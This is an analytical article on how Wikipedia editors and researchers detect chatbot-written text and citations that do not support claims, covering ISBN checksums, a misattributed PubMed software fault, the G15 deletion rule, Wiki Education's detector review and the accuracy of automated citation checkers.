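| 3-921156-53-x | The final X is in lower case | 3-921156-53-X |

Restoring the 978 prefix makes the second number valid. It does the same for another failed ISBN in the same article, so one person very likely shortened both.

The last number is correct except for the lowercase x. It appeared in more than a dozen articles about grapes and vines, presumably because editors had copied the same reference. The 1,500 therefore include repeated references as well as many harmless formatting differences. The editor didn't report how many ISBNs the site contained in total, so an error rate can't be calculated from the list.

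In one case, the editor looked for the correct ISBN on a web page selling the cited work, but the page gave a different ISBN that was also invalid. According to one viewer of his talk, Schindler said that some publishers don't understand the check digit and just add 1 to their previous ISBN. Most of the ISBNs these publishers print on real books will therefore be invalid.

The German editor also found an error that the checksum can't catch. The ISBN 0003221717 appeared with the same reference in 21 articles about castles. It passes the test, with a total of 77, but the editor concluded that no book had that number. People had added many invalid ISBNs to Wikipedia, and at least one false ISBN that passed the test, long before they could have got them from a chatbot.

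Volunteers on the English-language Wikipedia use a program called WPCleaner to list suspect ISBNs for repair. These lists also need checking. Three numbers on one of them, including 978-4-8641-0851-5 in the article on *The Future I Saw*, pass the arithmetic test, so the program must have flagged them for another reason, such as the position of the hyphens or a block of numbers it didn't recognise.

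An invalid ISBN is therefore a good reason to examine a reference, but many invalid ISBNs have nothing to do with chatbots. The date can help narrow down the cause.

As an invented example, suppose a scan finds 2,200 invalid ISBNs, of which editors added 1,700 in the 17 years before ChatGPT and 500 in the three years since. At the old rate of 100 a year, people would have made 300 of the 500 recent mistakes anyway, which leaves 200 for chatbots or some other new cause. But a scan finds only the errors that nobody has fixed. Editors have had more time to fix the old ones, so this method underestimates how often people used to make mistakes and overestimates how many recent mistakes came from chatbots.

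### Rat livers in a list of Disney films

An identifier check in March 2026 found real errors, but its author misjudged their cause. Polygnotus, in *Why is "Trypsin-sensitive photosynthetic activities in chloroplast membranes" cited*, an opinion piece for Wikipedia's community newspaper, *The Signpost*, looked for references to the first thousand entries in PubMed. The method had three steps:

1. Collect the titles of PubMed entries 1 to 1000.
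2. Search Wikipedia for articles that contain those titles.
3. Ask Claude to discard every article to which the paper might plausibly be relevant.

This turned up hundreds of articles. The page on the Arctic char, a fish, cited a paper called "Lorazepam in sexual disorders". A list of Disney television films cited a study of rat livers, and a list of Chicago's tallest buildings cited one on photosynthesis in algae.

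All these references would have passed an ordinary existence check, because the papers exist and the numbers belong to them. The fault appears only when someone compares the paper's subject with the article's, so Polygnotus designed a good check in that respect.

Polygnotus blamed chatbots, arguing that they had learned what a Wikipedia article looks like, including its PubMed numbers, without learning what the numbers are for. Other editors objected in the comments within hours. One found that the irrelevant paper in "Air pollution in Delhi" had been there since 2019, and another traced the citation about rat livers to 2020. A third, Suffusion of Yellow, recognised the problem as an old fault in VisualEditor, the Wikipedia software that lets people edit a page roughly as readers see it. An automatic filter had been tracking the fault since April 2019. Suffusion of Yellow admitted they had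 suspected something more sinister at the time.

Another commenter quoted a note from Wikipedia's guide to recognising machine-written text. According to the note, the fault occurred from 2018 to 2023, when many editors accidentally inserted references to PubMed entries with low numbers. The Disney list is given as an example.

The table in Polygnotus's article lists about 160 irrelevant references, and roughly 140 of them have PubMed numbers from 1 to 100. If a chatbot had picked numbers evenly between 1 and 1000, only about 16 would be that low. A chatbot imitating recent references would more likely produce eight-digit numbers. A single edit added 18 of the references, numbered between 11 and 58, to the article on the business executive Vivian Hunt. These look like footnote numbers that the software mistook for PubMed numbers, though the commenters don't explain exactly how the fault worked.

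One commenter suggested repeating the search with higher PubMed numbers, which would be a useful control because the software fault mainly produced low ones. If the search found just as many irrelevant papers among, say, entries 20,000,001 to 20,001,000, something other than the fault must have put them there.

### Checking when a reference first appeared

Wikipedia keeps a public history of each article, with the date and author of every edit. To find the edit that added a reference, a reader can check whether the reference appears in a version from the middle of the history, then repeat the check in the earlier half if it does or the later half if it doesn't. Each check halves the number of versions left, so about ten are enough for an article with 1,000 edits, unless someone removed the reference and put it back.

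The date would have ruled out chatbots for many of the PubMed references:

| When the reference first appeared | Could the software fault explain it? | Could a chatbot explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 to November 2022 | Yes | Very unlikely |
| December 2022 to the end of 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| 2024 or later | Probably not directly | Yes |

The date a reference was added doesn't prove whether a chatbot or a person produced it. An editor who copied a paragraph from one article to another in 2025 could have copied an irrelevant reference from 2019 with it. An automated account could also have added an early reference. One commenter thought the account behind the Delhi reference looked automated, and recalled serious trouble with such accounts in 2019.

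The mistake could have led to innocent editors being blocked. Another commenter proposed blocking anyone who adds nonsensical sources and can't explain why, but an editor whose software inserted a reference by accident might have no explanation, especially six years later. The editor who added the rat liver reference to the Disney list was still active in March 2026.

### The rule for deleting machine-written pages quickly

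In August 2025, Wikipedia's editors adopted a rule that treats false references as evidence of machine writing. Deleting an article normally takes a seven-day discussion, as heise's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* explains. The new rule, called G15, lets an administrator delete some machine-written pages immediately. *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content* lists three main signs:

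- **Text addressed to the user.** Examples are "Here is your Wikipedia article on" and "I hope that helps!"
- **Nonexistent references.** These include dead links, ISBNs with invalid checksums and DOIs that don't lead anywhere.
- **Nonsensical citations.** These include references that credit the wrong authors or publications.

Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* gives another example of a leftover chatbot phrase, "Up to my last training update". Its example of a nonsensical citation is a paper on beetles cited in an article about computer science.

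According to Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies*, G15 covers pages that "could only plausibly have been generated" by a language model and that presumably had no reasonable human review. The signs are meant to support both conclusions. A leftover phrase does so because it comes from a chatbot's reply and anyone who had read the page would have deleted it. There are exceptions, such as an article about chatbots that quotes the phrase.

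As with arXiv's ban, a false reference is better evidence of carelessness than of machine writing. An invalid ISBN can come from a slip, and a dead link may once have led to a real page. The PubMed references fit the third sign, since a study of rat livers has nothing to do with Disney films. An administrator who applied that sign without checking dates could repeat Polygnotus's mistake.

This has probably happened. One commenter on Polygnotus's article had long suspected that people wrote some of the articles that administrators deleted under G15 for nonsensical sources, but asked whether that mattered, since invented sources are a problem either way. It matters little to Wikipedia's readers, but more to the contributor, who now has a reputation for using AI, and to editors who want to know what went wrong, since blocking a contributor wouldn't have fixed VisualEditor.

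Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup advises editors to nominate an obviously machine-written, unreviewed page for deletion under G15 if it isn't worth keeping, for example because its subject is too obscure. If the subject deserves an article, the project advises them to rewrite the page or cut it down to a short outline.

### Why style is not enough for G15

Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing describes dozens of stylistic habits, such as inflated claims about a town's "enduring legacy". None of them is enough on its own for deletion under G15, which covers only the most objective signs, those that editors can confirm without arguing about tone. Earlier attempts to regulate AI text on Wikipedia often failed, heise reports, because nobody could prove beyond doubt that a machine had written a text.

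The guide also warns editors that their own judgement can be wrong. It cites research in which heavy users of language models correctly judged whether text was machine-written about 90% of the time, and concludes that a heavy user who tags ten pages as machine-written has probably accused one editor falsely. That is true if about half of the pages they check are machine-written. If only one in ten is, about five of the ten tags would be wrong.

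Style can still help an editor decide what to check. In one of the guide's examples, an article about a pancake restaurant in Adelaide claimed that a mention in ABC News coverage underscored the restaurant's "role as a well-known late-night venue". Chatbots often write this way, but so do people writing promotional text. The sentence also cited a reference that did not exist, which anyone could confirm.

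According to the guide, editors should not treat the wording itself as the problem. Removing the inflated phrases but leaving the invented references makes the article more dangerous, because the next reader has less reason to suspect it.

A simple text search can find some traces of a chatbot that are not references. The Decoder reports that since February 2025 ChatGPT has sometimes left the code "turn0search0" where it tried to add a link. A person is unlikely to type this code by accident, so it is better evidence of a chatbot than an invalid ISBN, but tidying up the text removes it.

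### The ban on chatbot text

G15 deals with pages that nobody reviewed. In November 2025, Wikipedia also adopted a guideline against using language models "to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch" (quoted in Willison, 2025), but it didn't cover additions to existing articles. On 20 March 2026, editors replaced it with a much broader ban, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and that support was overwhelming.

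The new guideline prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). Editors may ask a model for basic corrections to their own writing if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use one to translate articles from another language edition. In the German-language Wikipedia's own vote in February 2026, a clear majority favoured strict limits, according to Wikimedia Deutschland's *The Challenge of Generative AI* (2026).

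Before the ban, an editor who used a chatbot to expand an existing article and checked every source broke neither G15 nor the November guideline. Now that editor breaks a rule, but an identifier check will find nothing wrong. A style detector might flag the text, but it might also flag permitted corrections. Editors can therefore enforce the ban most easily against people whose text has other faults.

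One reason for the stricter rule was the speed of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the rule, told Adair that an agent can work around the clock and do far more damage than a human editor. Earlier that month, a suspected agent called TomWikiAssist had written several articles and edited others. Volunteers would need far longer to check every reference in that much text by hand than the agent needed to produce it.

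Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content allows editors to undo a series of someone's edits without reviewing each one, once they have established that the person has a history of using AI. The person must also have been blocked for using AI, become inactive or agreed to the clean-up, unless editors have reached a consensus that removal is appropriate. The edits must match the timing and pattern of others that were very likely machine-written.

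This guideline requires editors to work out when the person started using AI, the check that Polygnotus left out. It says that edits from before 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT was released, are very unlikely to be machine-written. Editors will still remove some sound human edits from after that date along with the rest. Any editor can restore them, but must first take responsibility for the text and check, among other things, that the cited sources support it.

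## Real sources that do not support the text

An editor who restores removed text to Wikipedia has to read its sources, because a reference can be real, correctly numbered and on topic without containing the claim. Wiki Education, which helps university classes write for Wikipedia, reviewed articles that a style detector had flagged and found this problem far more often than invented sources.

### A month with 178 articles

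About 19% of new active editors on the English-language Wikipedia come through Wiki Education's programmes. In the first half of 2025, its staff kept seeing signs of chatbot text in participants' work, such as bold words and bulleted lists in odd places. According to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (January 2026), these signs weren't necessarily a problem, since other editors can fix the style of an accurate article, but the staff wanted to know whether the articles were accurate.

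Sage Ross, the chief technology officer, ran all 3,078 new articles from the programmes since 2022 through Pangram, a style detector that made few errors in tests on ordinary text. Pangram flagged 178 (5.8%), none from before the release of ChatGPT. About half of the organisation's staff then spent a month in summer 2025 comparing the flagged articles with their sources.

They expected to find invented references, but only 7% of the articles had any. More than two-thirds failed because they contained plausible sentences citing real, relevant-looking sources that didn't include the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this fault.

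An existence check alone would therefore have caught about 12 of the 178 articles. Even if all 12 also contained unsupported claims, the check would have passed more than 100 articles with claims their sources didn't support. Reading the articles without the sources wouldn't have helped much either, since staff reported that most of the edits they later reverted had seemed acceptable on a cursory reading.

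The style detector was still useful because it reduced the number of articles to read. At the same pace, comparing all 3,078 articles with their sources would have taken half the staff about 17 months.

Repairing the articles took far longer than participants had probably spent on them. Staff moved recent work back to draft pages, cut some articles to short outlines and proposed deleting others. Other Wikipedia editors cancelled several of those proposals, even though Wiki Education considered the articles' content entirely hallucinated.

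### What the review did not compare

The staff read only the flagged articles, so we don't know how many of the other 2,900 would have failed the same test. They also didn't check any articles from before ChatGPT. They knew the detector had flagged everything they read, which may have made them stricter. They could have learned more from the same month's work by reading 89 flagged and 89 unflagged articles in random order, without knowing which were which.

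Wiki Education also didn't say how many unsupported sentences it took for an article to fail, so a failed article could have had one bad citation out of thirty or all thirty.

The number of machine-written articles that Pangram missed is also unknown. Wiki Education wrote in its July 2026 update that it had "no good way of assessing" these false negatives. An article disguised well enough to pass the detector could have had the same faults, and nobody would have compared it with its sources.

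The evidence about false alarms is better. Researchers used Pangram to check student edits made between 2015 and the launch of ChatGPT, and it classified all of them as human. But when Wiki Education began scanning participants' drafts later in 2025, Pangram wrongly flagged some bibliographies, which mix prose with references, and some outlines of headings and fragments. Wiki Education turned off the alerts for those exercises and began removing formatting before sending text to Pangram.

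Wiki Education's post recommends using Pangram across Wikipedia, but Pangram's maker donated access to the detector for this scanning, which is a reason for caution about the recommendation. The donation matters less for the finding about unsupported claims, which came from people reading sources.

### A request for the passage

In the second half of 2025, the scans produced 1,406 alerts, 314 of them for edits to live articles. Based on the earlier trend, Wiki Education had expected about 25% of participants to add chatbot text to live articles, but only 5% triggered an alert for one. It credits its training and warnings for the lower rate. Some participants may instead have learned to disguise the text, and the alerts couldn't show whether they had.

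According to the July update of Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), staff remove flagged text from live articles but don't treat the flag as proof that a chatbot wrote it. They ask the contributor to confirm every claim by quoting the source paragraph it summarises. If the contributor can do this, they may restore the text. Otherwise, staff ask them to leave it out.

A wrongly flagged student can clear up the matter by quoting the source. The researcher whose journal editor objected to "unusually high fluency" had no similar way to respond. Checking the sources can also settle the matter when a student insists on having written the text. In 2025, many instructors checked work that students swore was their own and found that the sources did not contain the claims.

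This test doesn't enforce Wikipedia's ban on chatbot text. A participant could pass with a paragraph written by a chatbot after finding support for every sentence, or fail with a paragraph they wrote themselves because their notes were poor. Wiki Education accepts this because it uses Pangram to find text that is likely to contain claims that fail verification, not to catch people cheating.

Wikipedia's editors took a similar approach to OKA, a group of translators who use AI. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* reports that a translator who receives four correct warnings within six months for content that "fails verification" will be blocked. The warnings don't depend on how the translation reads.

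Having to quote the supporting passage can expose careful writers' mistakes too. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes a rule that every quantitative claim in a set of criteria must match a word-for-word quotation from its source. Five of the 15 claims in the first draft failed. One contradicted its source and four were broader than the evidence, although the author had read the papers and had no deadline.

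### How to check one claim

A support check has four steps:

1. Isolate the claim that the reference is meant to support.
2. Obtain the source.
3. Find the passage that deals with the claim.
4. Judge whether the passage supports all of it, part of it or none of it.

*Exploration of automated verifiability checks*, a work log on Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikipedia's developers track their projects, has a good example for the first step. A sentence on Wikipedia describes Soundgarden as one of the first grunge bands to sign to a major label, A&M Records, in 1989. The sentence makes about four claims, and a source might support any combination of them.

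Suppose the reference leads to this (invented) magazine profile: "A&M's decision to sign Soundgarden surprised Seattle, where hardly any grunge band had a major-label deal."

| Part of the claim | Evidence in the profile | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soundgarden signed with A&M | Stated directly | Supported |
| It did so in 1989 | None | Not mentioned |
| A&M was a major label | Implied by "major-label deal" | Supported |
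| Few grunge bands had done this before | "Hardly any grunge band" | Supported |

The profile supports part of the sentence but gives no year, so an editor only needs a second source for the date. If the profile gave the year as 1990, it would contradict the sentence, and the editor would have to find out which date was right. If the magazine came out in 1989 and reported the signing as news, its publication date would support the year.

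None of this establishes when Soundgarden signed. *RefVerifier* (2026) distinguishes checking a claim against its cited source from fact-checking, which compares the claim with everything else known about the subject. A true claim can fail a support check because the cited source doesn't back it up, and a false claim can pass if the source contains the same error.

A source can be about the right topic and still not support the text that cites it. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives an example in which a text describes a Taylor series as a finite sum, but cites a page that defines Taylor series as infinite sums. Someone who only glanced at the page's title would approve the reference.

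The first step can go wrong when it's unclear which text a reference covers. Wikipedia's editors sometimes cite a source once at the start of a paragraph, or collect several references at the end. A checker that compares the whole paragraph with only the last reference may reject sentences that an earlier one supports.

### How often software agrees with people

Students in Wiki Education's courses added 49,500 references to Wikipedia in autumn 2025, according to the organization's *Reflecting on the Fall 2025 term for the Wikipedia Student Program*. Checking them all would take one person about two years of full-time work, even at five minutes each. Several groups have therefore tried using language models to check references.

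*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes SourceCheckup, one of the earlier systems. It splits a chatbot's medical answer into separate statements, downloads the web pages the chatbot cited and uses GPT-4 to judge whether each page supports each statement. A statement passes if at least one page supports it. GPT-4's judgments matched those of the majority of three doctors on 88% of 284 statement-source pairs, more often than the doctors agreed with one another on average.

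That comparison makes GPT-4 look slightly better than it may be, because a majority is more reliable than one person. Suppose three doctors are each right 85% of the time and make independent mistakes. Any two of them would agree on about 75% of the pairs. A model that is also right 85% of the time would agree with their majority on 81%, even though it is no better than any of them.

With this system, Wu and colleagues found that about 30% of the statements GPT-4 made when it could search the web had no support in the pages it cited. Those pages existed, so checking for invented addresses would not have caught these errors. The models tested are nearly three years old, and current ones may do much better.

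Later tests of automated checking give mixed results. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers judged 80 claims from long AI-written reports. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three models with two human annotators, who labelled separate sets of claims from AI search tools. *GANDR* (2026) tested a checker for legal answers against two people with legal training, counting only the 131 claims they agreed on.

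| Test | Judgement | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Does the page support the statement? | 88% |
| *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* | Do the sources fully support the claim? | 69% |
| *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* | Is the claim supported? | 80% to 95%, depending on the model and annotator |
| *GANDR* | Which of four verdicts applies? | 46% |

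The low figure for *GANDR* comes mostly from disagreement about the kind of fault. The checker often flagged the same claims as people did but gave the fault a different label, such as "miscited". It did better at detecting whether a claim needed attention at all. About 80% of the claims it flagged did, and it caught 87.5% of all the claims that needed attention.

The second of those percentages would probably be lower in ordinary use. The test used equal numbers of claims from each of the checker's four verdicts, so the checker had passed only about a quarter of them. If it passes most claims in practice, the faulty claims it passes will make up a larger share of all the faults.

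### Typical mistakes

Models can be too lenient or too strict. In 85% of the disagreements in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, the model accepted a claim as fully supported and the researcher didn't. In the test of AI search tools, GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that one annotator had accepted, apparently because it applied the rule against overstatement more strictly.

Models also confuse sources that don't mention a claim with sources that contradict it. *LLMpedia* (2026) found that people and its model disagreed most about claims the model labeled refuted. The developers added a rule that changes the verdict from refuted to insufficient evidence if the model's explanation contains a phrase like "does not mention".

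Automated checks can also flag details that no editor would question. A small open model tested for Wikipedia disagreed with the human verdict on five supported claims in a test of 37 statements of all kinds. In two cases, the text it received lacked the publication date. In another, it flagged a lack of evidence that the singer Sabrina Carpenter is American. It also flagged the word "many" because the source gave only a few examples, an objection a person might reasonably have raised too.

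People don't always agree on these judgements either. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), two biotechnology students and two models rated 100 biomedical answers, including many difficult ones. At least three of the four raters agreed in only 45% of cases on whether the evidence supported the answer. Some of the software's apparent errors may therefore be reasonable differences of opinion.

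### Why the detector and the support check work well together

The Wikipedia editor Alaexis maintains a tool that checks a reference when a reader clicks on it. Alaexis reports in *AI Source Verification* that the tool catches about 70% of citations that don't support the text and wrongly flags fewer than 15% of those that do. In Alaexis's experience, 1 in every 20 to 50 references checked has a real problem, so most of the tool's alarms are false.

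The table applies those rates to 1,000 citations, with a false-alarm rate of 15%. The last row is for a hypothetical set of articles in which half the citations are bad, a share that seems cautious for articles like those Wiki Education reviewed.

| Citations that don't support the text | Bad citations flagged | Good citations flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 14 | 147 | 9% |
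| 1 in 20 | 35 | 143 | 20% |
| 1 in 2 | 350 | 75 | 82% |

The same tool is useful on suspicious articles but a nuisance on ordinary ones. An editor could first run a style detector to find articles where bad citations are common, then use the tool to decide which sources to read first. The 82% figure assumes that the tool works equally well on machine-written text, which may be harder to check because its claims sound so much like what the source would contain.

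### Sources that software cannot open

A checker can't judge a source that it can't read. In the Wikimedia test, a developer started with 300 edits from December 2025 in which someone had added a reference. Eight had since been deleted. Another 41 gave the software nothing to compare, often because they cited a book without a web address. For the remaining 251, it tried to download the source:

| Result | Edits |
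|---|---|
| The page loaded | 192 |
| The site refused the request or the page was missing | 46 |
| The site never answered | 13 |

Some of the 192 pages were useless too, because they showed only a paywall or an abstract. The developer estimated that the software couldn't evaluate almost half of all new citations, and expected that share to grow as more sites block automated visitors.

Wikimedia Phabricator's *[Signal] Identify cases where reference does not support published claim* warns that a blocked request can cause a false alarm, which is also a problem for reference checkers. It is safer for the tool to report "unable to check" and leave the source to a person with a library card or a subscription. Alaexis's tool lets users paste in paywalled text, but they have to obtain it first.

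These failures also limit what we can conclude from the tests, since software is usually tested on sources it can open. Articles about local history or law may rely mainly on printed books. If a chatbot cited only real books, its text would escape almost all automatic checking, and someone would have to look up the cited pages by hand.

For now, Wikipedia's developers plan to show the results as suggestions. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Deploy Source Verification as an experimental suggestion*, only editors with at least 250 edits would see them. Experienced editors are more likely to recognise a false alarm, which might lead a newcomer to delete a good reference. The workload would still be large, since editors using VisualEditor made 78,460 edits that added a citation in December 2025, and checking half of them would mean nearly one a minute.

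### How often people misreport their sources

People cited sources for claims the sources didn't contain long before chatbots did. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies of about 32,000 "quotations", which in this research are any statements credited to a source, whether or not they repeat its words. They estimate that 16.9% were wrong in some way and that 8.0% had major errors, which usually meant that the source didn't support the claim at all.

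One major error reported in a 1985 study was a claim that immediate memory remains intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder. The sources cited for the claim didn't mention the syndrome. The study also reported a minor error, in which a paper gave "42 patients" where its source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

The quotations appeared between 1984 and 2022, so chatbots can't have written more than a few of them. The error rate didn't improve over those four decades. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), an earlier review, put the rate at 25.4%. The new review's figure is lower because the counting method changed. Some studies report only how many references they checked, and for those the new review estimates how many statements cited the references. The new method gives 17.0% for the older studies.

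Judging these errors involves some opinion, but agreement between raters averaged 0.73 in the seven studies that measured it, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Error rates varied widely between studies, so 16.9% is a poor prediction for any one journal. Many of the causes are innocent. An author may misread a paper, or rewrite a sentence during revision and forget to change the reference.

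Estimates vary for how often Wikipedia's own citations fail to support its text. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (Walden, Ricci and colleagues, 2026) studied biographies of 1,485 people and found that 29.5% of the claims in the main text had no support in the publicly available sources cited for them, and another 35.7% had partial support. Alaexis found genuine problems in only 2% to 5% of references.

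Much of that gap probably comes from differences in what was counted as a problem. Walden and colleagues used a model to break every sentence into small claims, some as trivial as "There was a cabinet", and judge each one separately. The model's scores agreed reasonably well with people's on a trial set of 160 claims. Alaexis counted problems that an editor would want to fix. The biographies may include some chatbot text, but nothing suggests that it accounts for much of the 29.5%.

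New editors seem to do worse. The Wikimedia developer's first 51 claims all came from people with fewer than ten edits. The cited sources fully supported about 30% of the claims, partly supported 25% and did not support 25%. The rest cited sources in other languages or pages that wouldn't open. Some of these people may have used chatbots, since the edits date from December 2025. Wiki Education's participants are mostly new editors too, so the lack of a comparison with their unflagged articles matters more.

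These rates limit what we can conclude from Wiki Education's finding that two-thirds of the flagged articles failed. If an article has 20 cited claims, and each has a 29.5% chance of being unsupported, the chance that all 20 are sound is less than 1 in 1,000. If one unsupported claim were enough to fail an article, nearly every human-written article of that length would fail too. Even at the 8% rate of major errors in medical journals, 81% of such articles would contain at least one.

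The stronger evidence is that in most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence was unsupported by its source. If the error rate were 29.5% and mistakes were independent, fewer than one in ten million articles with 20 cited claims would have 18 or more unsupported. But mistakes aren't independent, because a careless author is careless throughout. Someone who wrote an article from memory and then attached sources that looked relevant could produce the same pattern without a chatbot.
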